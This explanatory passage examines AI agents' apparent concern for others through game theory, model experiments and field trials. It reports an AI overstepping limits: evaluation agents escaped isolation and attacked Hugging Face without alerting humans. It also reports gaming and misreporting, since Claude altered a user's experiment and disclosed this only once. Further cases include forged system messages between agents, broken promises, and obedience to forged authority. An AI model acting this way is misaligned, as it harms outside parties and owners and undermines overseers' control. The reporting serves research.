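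The Reciprocator, however, measures help against what the partner usually does, so a partner that always cooperates eventually gets no credit for it. The bonus then fades, and the Reciprocator's selfish reward leads it to defect. The partner retaliates, the account becomes active again, and cooperation resumes. In one run, this cycle repeated throughout training. A purchasing agent built this way would take its most reliable suppliers for granted and treat them badly until they complained.

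Reciprocation also requires a lot of information. The Reciprocators saw every action and every reward in the game, whereas a purchasing agent can't see how much a discount costs a supplier. Retaliation changes a partner's behavior only if the partner learns from it. If the partner doesn't learn, a Reciprocator can at least withdraw its help, which a fixed altruist never does.

### Sharing rewards by agreement

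Under the reward-sharing agreements that Willis and colleagues propose, described at the start, an agent doesn't need to judge a partner's character, because it keeps its rewards if the partner won't sign.

Two players in the prisoner's dilemma can each keep up to three quarters, but in larger groups the amount depends on who affects whom. Suppose that cooperating still costs 1 and creates a benefit of 3. If the benefit is spread equally over everyone else in a group of n, each agent can keep at most

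3 / (n + 2)

of its reward, which is 60% for three agents but only 25% for ten. If the agents instead stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps a single neighbour, they can all keep 75% however large the ring is, as long as each pays the neighbour whose help it needs. Willis and colleagues find the cheapest arrangement with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints. It has to check every combination of actions, so 20 agents with two options each already produce more than 10 million constraints.

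*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that unfold over many steps, where nobody can write down all the combinations. The method is to train selfish learners, then gradually raise the share of reward that they exchange until their behaviour switches from selfish to collective. This gives an estimate of the smallest share that works. Because the estimate comes from particular learners, agents that learn differently might need a different share.

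Agents won't always want to sign a transfer agreement. In Chicken, where cooperating is the best response to a defector, a player who is confident that the other will cooperate expects to get 4 by defecting. Under the agreement it would get 3, so it refuses. Willis and colleagues conclude that in such games no transfer agreement is rational for every belief a player might hold.

Players can also disagree about how the rewards are divided. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, one player has three times as much at stake as the other. If both cooperate, they earn 9 and 3, but after the transfers each has 6. The player with more at stake still does better than the 3 it would get if both defected, but it might reasonably demand more. Willis and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold part of the money and return some of it to players who cooperated.

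A supplier that signs such an agreement gains nothing by appearing needy, because its share depends on what the company earns. But the two sides must be able to enforce the agreement and check each other's earnings, and a supplier that must hand over a quarter of its profit has a good reason to underreport it.

### Contracts and programs that read each other

Agents can also agree on what to do instead of what to pay. Willis and colleagues review several such schemes. In some, agents sign contracts that require particular actions, and in others one side pays the other to act. These can be very effective, but someone has to specify the right action for every situation that might arise, and a long interaction has too many situations for that. In another scheme, called disarmament, an agent gives up some of its own options, such as the ability to defect. This doesn't require the other side to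 promise anything, but it can't solve every dilemma.

Courts can enforce such contracts between companies. "Smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met, can do so without a court.

The most unusual option is available only to software. In a program game, each side submits a program to act for it, and the programs can read or simulate one another before they choose. The simplest cooperative program is

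cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect

In the benefit-and-cost game, two copies of this program get 2 each, and a defector that meets a copy gets 0. Neither player needs to care about the other, and neither can exploit the other.

The program is fragile, because two companies whose programs differ by a single character will defect against each other. A more flexible program could simulate the other one and do whatever it does, but if both programs do this, the simulations never end. They can avoid this by cooperating 5% of the time without simulating the other. Two such programs then always cooperate, since every chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. A program that always defects gets the benefit of 3 in only 5% of rounds against the simulating program, or 0.15 on average, when it could have had 2 by cooperating.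 The simulating program loses an average of 0.05 per round to it.

This would be harder with agents based on language models. The other side could learn little about what a model will do by reading its code, so they would have to run a copy of it. A company may not want to give a supplier a copy of its negotiating agent, since the supplier could rehearse the negotiation thousands of times and then use the approach that got the best price.

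## Controlled tests of language models

Researchers run experiments to learn how language models treat others, much as a supplier might rehearse against a copy of a negotiating agent. They can't set λ as they can in a simulated learner, because nobody wrote a weight into these models. Instead, they put a model in a situation where it must give something up to help someone, and count how often it helps. The model may help out of something like concern, but it may also be following instructions, repeating a habit from training or reasoning badly about its own interests.

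### Who helps whom

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how five models treat other AI agents. In each of seven settings, the model could help or protect another agent, although its instructions didn't ask it to:

- Compute queue: the model has six jobs that just fit into the time left on a shared cluster. A second agent can run its own six short jobs only if the model gives up a place.
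- Test runner: the model has just enough capacity for its six batches of software tests. A quarter of that capacity would clear all 12 of a second agent's smaller batches.
- Purchasing: the model has just enough money for the six items on its list. By giving up one, it can pay for all eight items on a second agent's list.
- Manager: an automated reviewer insults an agent that works for the model.
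- Peer: an agent on a shared forum is failing at a difficult proof.
- Monitor: the model reviews a conversation in which one agent abuses another. It can step in, but then other conversations go unreviewed.
- Researcher: a user asks the model to build an experiment that could be bad for the AI system under study, if that system has any welfare.

The table covers the first six. The queue column gives the share of its own jobs that the model gave up, and the others give the share of sessions in which it helped. Most figures rest on about 100 sessions:

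| Model | Queue | Test runner | Purchasing | Comforted subagent | Comforted or praised peer | Stepped in as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% | 69% | 15% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% | 16% | 5% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% | 45% | 22% | 62% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% | 34% | 30% | 56% |

Claude showed apparent concern 38% of the time on average across all seven settings, compared with 27–32% for the other models. Claude comforted its subagent most often but was by far the least willing to share test capacity.

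No fixed weight (λ) on the other agent's output could explain how often GPT-5.5 gave resources away in these two tests. In the test-runner task, a model that gave away a quarter of its capacity finished two fewer batches and let the other agent finish 12. In the purchasing task, a model that gave resources away bought one item fewer, and the other agent bought eight. If we count finished items, any agent with λ above 1/6 should give resources away in both tasks, but GPT-5.5 did so in 95% of sessions in one and 3% in the other.

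The instructions probably explain much of this gap. The test-runner prompt told the model to do what the situation called for, while the purchasing prompt told it to complete its assigned task. In one purchasing session, GPT-5.5 answered every request by repeating that a transfer would stop it from finishing its required list. Claude's giving with the test runner also depended on the prompt. It rose to the maximum when the prompt made Claude responsible for dividing capacity among all the agents and fell to the minimum when the prompt made it responsible for its own service, so a principal can apparently remove much of this generosity with a one-sentence instruction.

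### A familiar name

Claude helped other Claude models in 48% of cases and models from other companies in 36%. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse, partly because they seldom asked for anything. To find out what Claude was responding to, Cassel and colleagues ran the purchasing test another 320 times and varied the other agent's label separately from the model behind it. These are the shares of sessions in which Claude gave the money:

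| Other agent's actual model | Labelled Claude Opus 4.8 | Labelled GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

The label made a large difference and the actual model made almost none. In this test the environment supplied the label, so the other agent couldn't lie about it, but in an open marketplace a supplier's agent could falsely claim to be Claude.

Claude's reasoning summaries suggest that shared identity mattered more than sympathy. In some sessions, Claude reasoned that two copies of itself weren't really competing, or that it could trust a copy's proposal. That reasoning makes some sense inside one department with one budget, but it would be a mistake in a negotiation between companies, where a copy of Claude working for the supplier is trying to get the price the supplier wants. The principal might not notice the mistake, because Claude didn't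 mention the other agent's identity in 71% of the transcripts with another Claude.

The strength of the bias varied across tests. It was close to zero when Claude managed a subagent or met a struggling peer. The monitor test initially showed a gap, but the gap disappeared when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test.

### Distress as a lever

A supplier's agent might also get help by sounding desperate. Cassel and colleagues tested this with 750 separate decisions by Claude Opus 4.8. Each time, Claude had about 12 minutes left, its own task needed nearly all of them, and a message had arrived from an agent working on a proof. Claude could reply or carry on with its own work. Only the message varied:

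| Distress | What the message conveyed | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|
| None | steady progress | 2 of 150 (1%) |
| Mild | slower than hoped, but with a plan | 0 of 150 (0%) |
| Moderate | not working out, now regrouping | 1 of 150 (1%) |
| High | stuck for hours, frustrated, doubting it can finish | 142 of 150 (95%) |
| Extreme | completely stuck, exhausted, feeling like a failure | 150 of 150 (100%) |

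The jump is striking because a separate model, asked to rate the distress in each message from 0 to 3, gave both the moderate and high versions a 2. However, the high version is also the first in which the agent says it is stuck, while in the moderate one it suggests that it has the problem under control. Claude may therefore have been responding to the need for help rather than the feelings. The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to exploit Claude, because a message can easily express either one, whereas in Lagerlöf's model of the Samaritan's dilemma, a poor recipient could prove its need only by doing something expensive.

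The test probably overstates the effect of expressing distress, because it gave Claude only one message and two options. In the live version of the peer setting, where Claude had real work to do and could ignore the forum, it comforted or praised the struggling agent in 15% of sessions and offered practical help in 3%. Over 80 sessions as the struggling agent, Grok sent 6,730 messages to other models, mostly repetitive updates, but received support in only one session.

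As a monitor, Claude also stepped in less often when doing so left more conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when at most one other conversation would go unreviewed, 48% of the time when 30 would, and 18% when 200 would. These figures exclude three of the six conversations, in which Claude nearly always stepped in however many others went unreviewed. An agent with a fixed λ would have switched from always stepping in to never stepping in at a single threshold, but the gradual decline gives the principal some of the same protection.

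### When asking fails

In the compute queue, some agents that couldn't get a place tried to cheat. Gemini made 222 of the 273 attempts to manipulate the system, and it made at least one in 61% of its sessions as the agent in need. Ten times, it sent a message disguised as a system message. In one, it told Kimi that the simulation was over, and that Kimi had scored 100% and should now cancel its jobs as a final clean-up step.

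These forgeries generally failed. The targets recognised that the messages came from the other agent, and Kimi refused to cancel anything. When a machine later broke down, Kimi could tell that this failure was real because the scheduler itself had reported it. The scheduler's permissions blocked all 153 attempts to cancel or change the other agent's jobs, but they did not stop some agents from tampering with their own.

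Honest requests worked much better than forged messages. When Grok was the agent in need, it asked for resources in only 23% of sessions, and other agents gave up 10% of their jobs for it. The other four models asked in at least 86% of sessions, and other agents gave up 21–28% of their jobs for them. In one purchasing session, Claude hesitated to give money because it expected to lose its first-aid supplies. The other agent showed that Claude could give up some desk chairs instead, and Claude admitted its error and sent the money. The ten forged messages were too few and too crude to show that models are hard to deceive. A false claim about need in an ordinary message would be harder to recognise than a fake system notice.

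### What lies behind the help

Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent concern. A model might help because it values the recipient's welfare, but it might also help because it dislikes text that sounds distressed, imitates human manners, extends its usual helpfulness to anyone who asks, or assumes that all the agents share a goal. Some of Claude's behaviour is consistent with real concern. It helped more when the other agent sounded worse off and less when helping required a greater sacrifice. When users asked it to experiment on open models of different sizes, it objected more often on behalf of the larger ones, which it may consider more likely to have experiences.

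Other results fit less well. When a user asked for a test of how models cope with impossible tasks, Claude added protections for the test subject in 51% of programs if the user gave no reason for the research, and in 98% if the user gave AI welfare as the reason.

Such protections may make the user's experiment less reliable. In 56% of a sample of 160 of these programs, Claude hinted to the test subject that the task might be impossible, which can change the behaviour the user wanted to measure. It pointed out the wording to the user only once. Cassel and colleagues concluded that this was an oversight and not sabotage, since Claude nearly always disclosed that it had given the subject a way to stop.

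### Giving that helps nobody

One way to separate concern from habit is to test whether a model gives when nobody can benefit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) reports such a test, using five models and 3,950 games. Six players start each game with 40 units apiece, and in each of ten rounds a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. The target for the pool is 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally. If the pool ends below the target, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

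When the probability is zero, a contribution reduces the player's own payoff and does nothing for anyone else. The first two columns below show what each player contributed in that case, with the ordinary prompt and with a prompt that said only the player's own payoff mattered. The last two show what a model contributed next to five scripted players who never gave anything, before and after the target had moved out of reach:

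| Model | No risk | No risk, selfish goal stated | Partners give nothing: before | Partners give nothing: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Four of the five models contributed to a pool that protected nothing. Neither altruism nor fear of the catastrophe can explain this, and the models seem to have defaulted to an equal split. Stating the goal eliminated most of the wasted contributions for three of those four, which suggests that the original prompt had not made the goal clear.

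When its partners gave nothing, a model's early contributions were still reasonable because it didn't yet know how the others would play. After six or seven rounds, the pool could no longer reach 120 even if everyone contributed the maximum. Three models then stopped contributing almost completely. Qwen and Grok continued, and Qwen contributed more in total than it did when playing with copies of itself. Some of this continued giving may be due to arithmetic errors, since the players had to add up the pool themselves.

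Generous models attracted free riders. GPT-5.6 Luna usually contributed 20 units, but it contributed only 10.5 when grouped with five copies of Grok, which gave far more than its share. Grok earned less than every model it played with. Qwen also contributed too little, but weak strategic reasoning is a better explanation for this than selfishness. It usually contributed 2 units per round and then nothing in the last round, even when this made its group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini players always succeeded, but only 11 of 30 groups did when one Qwen player replaced a Gemini. By skipping the last contribution, Qwen saved 2 units but risked everything it had left.

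### Partners who defect

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games over 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude cooperated 57% of the time even in the last of ten rounds, when its partner could no longer reward or punish it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases until the ninth round and never in the tenth.

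Suppose Claude and Gemini play the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, where two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. If both cooperate for nine rounds and only Gemini defects in the tenth, Gemini finishes with 32 points and Claude with 27. Claude would have had 28 if it had also defected, so cooperating in the last round loses it only one point. The loss is small because Gemini had a reason to cooperate until then. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it simply doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

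A company can't assume that this disposition will survive an upgrade. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative.

Some models' cooperation also seems to depend little on whether they keep the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93% to 88%.

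Contract games give the opposite impression. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models act as customers and suppliers who agree on terms and then decide whether to keep them. Against a partner that broke the contract immediately, the models retaliated in 89.5–100% of relevant games, and they rarely kept complying while the partner exploited them. They also often cheated honest partners. A preliminary analysis classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. Models that look soft in an abstract game may behave differently when the prompt describes a business deal.

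Cooperation can also fail because models interpret the same words differently. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five, where each agent announced its plan before acting. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. As a result, some models did better than others from the first round, and the gaps remained after ten rounds. A model that did worse doesn't necessarily care more about others, since it may only have believed their announcements. Broken promises are not always selfish, either. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which made the whole group better off.

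### Trust after a bad record

How a model treats others also depends on what it expects of them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about people who use AI. One copy read that users mostly want to help others, and another read that users mostly want to exploit others. Each copy then played a trust game in which it could send some of its $10 to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return as much as they liked.

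Before deciding, the model could see how the other player had treated earlier partners. When the record showed three exchanges in which that player had returned little, both versions sent nothing. When it showed ten, the version with the rosy view of users sent $4.30, while the suspicious version sent $0.08. Neither concern nor trust explains well why more evidence of exploitation made the first version more generous. It may have been copying the earlier senders, whose payments fill the longer record, but the reason matters less to a principal than the lost money.

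The suspicious version was cautious mainly toward people. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same bad record decided how much to return.

### Sharing a lake

Kumar and colleagues also had five agents fish in a shared lake that holds 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to that limit, so the stock never runs out if each agent takes 10 tons a month. Groups made up of the original model still had fish after all 12 months. When one suspicious agent replaced a member, all 15 groups ran out early, after 3.7 months on average.

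The suspicious agent took 23.3 tons in the first month. When the others objected, it often apologised and promised to take less, but in 82% of the months after a promise, it took more than it had promised. In one run, it chose a catch slightly above the agreed limit because it expected to be able to explain away the excess. The others could talk to it but couldn't fine or exclude it, so the result is as much evidence about weak rules as about trusting partners.

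A kinder view of people didn't make groups more successful. Only 6 of the 15 groups made up entirely of the version that expected helpful users lasted 12 months, whereas groups of the original model always did. The extra training may have damaged some of the model's other abilities, since the trained versions sometimes failed to answer in the required format.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told agents based on seven older models to be altruistic or selfish, then let them fish in a lake without explaining how catches affected the stock. Each agent had to eat every round, and a run ended when the fish ran out or an agent starved. When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted longer if they were altruistic. When fish grew back quickly, groups of smaller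 models often lasted longer if they were selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

Here, altruism can leave the whole group worse off even if no one exploits it. However, the altruists had instructions such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", which express more concern for the lake than for other agents, and the smaller models may have followed them too literally. The experiment had only ten runs per condition, and the share of altruists explained about 2% of the variation in how long groups lasted.

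### Help that others rely on

Agents in a team often depend on someone else to check for dangers. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied when a model will do this if most of the benefit goes to others. The model can take a sure reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. If it then warns the partner, the team earns 1, which the two agents split in fixed shares.

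Suppose the fee is 0.1 and the model's share is 20%. Checking means giving up 0.45 to receive 0.2, a loss of 0.25, but the partner gains at least 0.8. A selfish agent wouldn't check, while any agent with λ above about 0.31 would.

Malenfant ran 3,015 such decisions per model with scripted partners who always did their part. When checking lowered the model's own payoff, Claude Fable 5 still checked 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 checked 46.3% of the time. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they understood that checking would leave them worse off. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely. It never checked when its share of the reward was small enough that checking would have left it slightly worse off, so partners who relied on it would have been unprotected in those cases.

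Even here, a fixed weight describes the helpers badly. With λ below 1, an agent should be most willing to help when its own loss is smallest, but Opus checked in only 14.8% of decisions just below its break-even point, less often than when it stood to lose more. Fable's generosity disappeared in a version of the game where its partner was also a model that had to choose. With a fee of 0.15, it paid for the check in 5.6% of cases, and the teams never succeeded at any fee.

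The models' stated reasons suggest that safety training may be responsible. The models sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that preventing the partner's unsafe choice came first, which is different from caring about the partner's payoff. The partners in the main test followed a script, so the test can't show whether other agents would check less themselves if they knew that Fable would step in, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma.

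### Concessions in negotiations

Instructing agents to be nice makes them concede more in negotiations. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents played buyers who wanted a refund. Those prompted to be agreeable had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while those prompted to be disagreeable had given up less than 10%. The agreeable buyers also reached agreement more often. But if they settle for 60% of the refund and disagreeable buyers settle for 90%, they recover more on average only if they reach agreement more than 1.5 times as often.

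Language models told to negotiate hard don't always do so. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compared language models and simple programs in the role of carriers negotiating with a freight broker. When both had tough personas, the models reached a deal 63% of the time and the programs 4.4%. The broker's savings score against these tough carriers was 0.658 with the models and 0.409 with the programs. The models' extra deals may have left the carriers better off, since a deal above cost pays more than walking away. But a broker who learns that such an agent tends to keep negotiating has little reason to believe its threats to leave.

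Several results suggest that models make concessions because they bargain poorly rather than because they care about the other side. Affonso found that the models that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less in bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents accurately inferred what the other side wanted but often gave it away without getting much in return. The better-informed side frequently made the worse trades. Requiring agents to say what they wanted for each concession made individual offers look cleverer but didn't make the final agreements more efficient. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains from a supply deal and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

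A polite agent that bargains poorly can seem to be acting out of kindness. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes an "accepter" style, illustrated by GPT-5.4 as a seller, in which the agent makes many small concessions, thanks the other side for its patience and finally accepts the other side's price. A company could test whether a purchasing agent behaves this way out of concern for the supplier by having it negotiate with a random price generator that represents nobody. If the agent concedes just as much, concern for the supplier isn't the reason, and lowering λ wouldn't help.

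## Deployed agents and field trials

A company running an agent in the field can rarely replace a real customer with a random price generator, so it has to infer why the agent was generous from how the agent behaves. Concern, obedience and poor judgement tend to produce different behaviour. If the agent acts out of concern, it should give more when the other party gains more. If it is being obedient, it should do what someone tells it even when nobody benefits. If its judgement is poor, it should also make mistakes that help no one, such as turning down a profitable sale.

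### A guilty agent

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, long-term memory files and access to a chat server. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One test was whether guilt could push an agent to concede too much.

The agent, called Ash, really had done something wrong. It had published an account of its first week of work that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel that this felt like a violation of privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. Alex dismissed this and every later offer as inadequate, and Ash's concessions grew:

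1. It showed Alex the full document.
2. It deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files.
3. It refused to reveal the whole of its main memory file, but offered a record of what it had removed.
4. It offered to delete that file completely, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate.
5. It agreed to leave the server, and refused to respond to other users.

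Ash never agreed to delete its memory file, even when Alex offered forgiveness in return and another agent argued that losing its memory wouldn't mean ceasing to exist. It gave up its promise to leave much more easily. Ash had been promising to go for more than an hour when its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

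Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash confused making amends with obeying, and that its training to be helpful and to respond to distress made it exploitable. Concern for Alex explains the first offer well, since removing a name helps the person named and barely affects the owner, but it doesn't explain the last concession well. Leaving the server did little more for Alex than removing the names had done, and it deprived everyone else of the agent's help, which an agent that gave weight to all of its users would have considered. Ash also changed its mind when its owner spoke, although Alex was no less upset. Ash therefore seems to have made the later concessions mainly out of obedience to whoever was pressing it, after concern, or something like it, first made it responsive to Alex.

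Ash's poor judgement made things worse. Ash said its record of Alex was gone, but the current conversation still contained the names. A second researcher noticed this, which let Alex accuse Ash of lying. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to block messages. Even an agent with perfect judgement would have struggled to make that refusal credible.

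Obedience is enough to explain other cases from the same trial. A researcher with no authority over two of the agents told them to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) at their owner's expense. Another researcher asked two agents to remember every conversation they had together. Each kept an ever-growing file, and their owner paid for the storage. Carrying out these requests gave nobody a benefit that an agent concerned for others would have wanted to provide.

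### A shop that gave things away

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an AI agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. It was instructed to make a profit, but it lost money.

Customers persuaded Claudius to give them many discount codes. It let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items such as a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

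Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests like these. That willingness could reflect concern, obedience or both. However, the worst single loss came from Claudius quoting prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Employees had started ordering the cubes as a joke, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. A customer could profit without persuading Claudius of anything, just by accepting the quoted price.

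Claudius also made mistakes that a kind shopkeeper would have avoided. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. Selling it would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for a drink that employees could take for free from a fridge next to the shop, even after a customer pointed this out. Much of its apparent generosity may therefore have been bad business sense that happened to favour the customer.

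### Procedures and a lenient manager

The second phase used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools. A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), found that one of the most effective changes was forcing the agent to follow procedures. It had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

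Checking costs doesn't make an agent care less about its customers. So if the checks helped as much as they seem to have, a good part of the losses came from the agent not knowing its costs. But at the same time, the models improved, stronger prompts discouraged unwise discounts, and Anthropic says employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts and giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

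A refund can give away much more than a discount. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20, for a total of $700. If it then cuts discounts by 80% and triples refunds, it grants 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which still total $700. If the shop measured only discounts, it would think it had solved the problem.

Buchanan's supporters recommend delegating refusals to someone who only applies the rules. Cash was poorly suited to that role because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots. A fixed limit on refunds would have been stricter than Cash.

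Anthropic suspected that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, and wrote that the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation fits the approvals and refunds, but poor judgement better explains some other mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which US law forbids, and one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager.

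### Forged authority

Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop for three weeks. In the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, the first version held firm with a handful of customers but weakened once nearly 70 journalists could negotiate with it. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it made everything free, supposedly for a day. Another ordered it to stop charging, citing a company rule he had invented, and it set every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

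For a while, the second version, with Cash as manager, rejected requests for lower prices. Then a journalist produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Cash discussed the minutes with Claudius and accepted them, and everything was free again.

The journalists in these two episodes claimed authority and did not need to plead hardship. The agents complied without checking, so obedience and poor judgement explain the losses better than concern for others does. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup that built and ran the shop, also thought that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its working memory filled with conversations.

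The journalist also supplied a fake company charter under which the business's mission "shall include fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. In effect, a customer wrote concern for customers into the agent's objective. A selfish agent is therefore open to this kind of exploitation too if it takes its objective from any official-looking document.

Later agents may be harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying the vending business now runs so well that he doubts humans could do much better, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. In a separate trial, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick another of the startup's agents, Vendo, into buying things it shouldn't. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named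 senior staff.

This is encouraging, but refusing firearms doesn't show that an agent will refuse a discount, since models have safety training against supplying firearms and are under pressure to be helpful about discounts. Vendo's judgement was also still unreliable. While handling dozens of requests at once, it recorded orders it had never placed, then bought everything the night before the event.

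### Friendly traders

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent first interviewed the employee it represented about what to buy or sell, at what price, and how to negotiate. It then dealt with the other agents without human help, so it faced no customers trying to talk it into things. In the market whose deals the employees actually honoured, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000.

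Some owners asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to negotiate hard. The instruction to negotiate hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview.

This result seems to conflict with the simulated refund negotiations, in which agreeable agents gave up far more than disagreeable ones. One possible reason is that the traders knew roughly what price their owners wanted and had many other agents to trade with, so a friendly agent could be pleasant without accepting a bad offer. The trial was also small and conducted among colleagues, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

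The model's strength mattered more. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the versions, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. This again suggests that a company worried about what its agent gives away has more reason to look at the agent's skill than at its kindness.

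### Agents that help other agents

In every case so far, the agent gave something to a person or traded with another agent on its owner's behalf. An agent that cares about other AI agents creates a separate risk, because it may use its owner's resources to help them even when no one has asked it to negotiate with them.

The clearest case is from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined the agents' records. They found that agents freely shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and were generally inclined to help their "peers" (Wijk, Cotra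 and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Helping peers was rarely the main reason for joining the attack. An AI analyst labelled the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, often several per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about how the evaluation was scored, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely.

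Some agents went further and ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. Several of these agents believed that they had already spoiled their own scores, so their sacrifices are weak evidence of how much they cared about the others. Suppose an experiment would destroy an agent's chance of passing and raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each, giving three extra passes on average. An agent that was otherwise certain to pass would volunteer only if its λ were above 1/3, while an agent with only a 5% chance of passing would volunteer if its λ were above 1/60.

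Other agents used this knowledge to look for volunteers with little of their budget left and press them to go ahead. One argued that a volunteer had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds. That volunteer hesitated but seems to have agreed. Another agent decided against its own experiment because the risk to its task was too great for what the others would learn, which suggests that its concern for them had limits.

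The agents' concern was also selective. Equal concern for everyone affected would have included Hugging Face and its customers. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons, but most took part, and none tried to alert a human.

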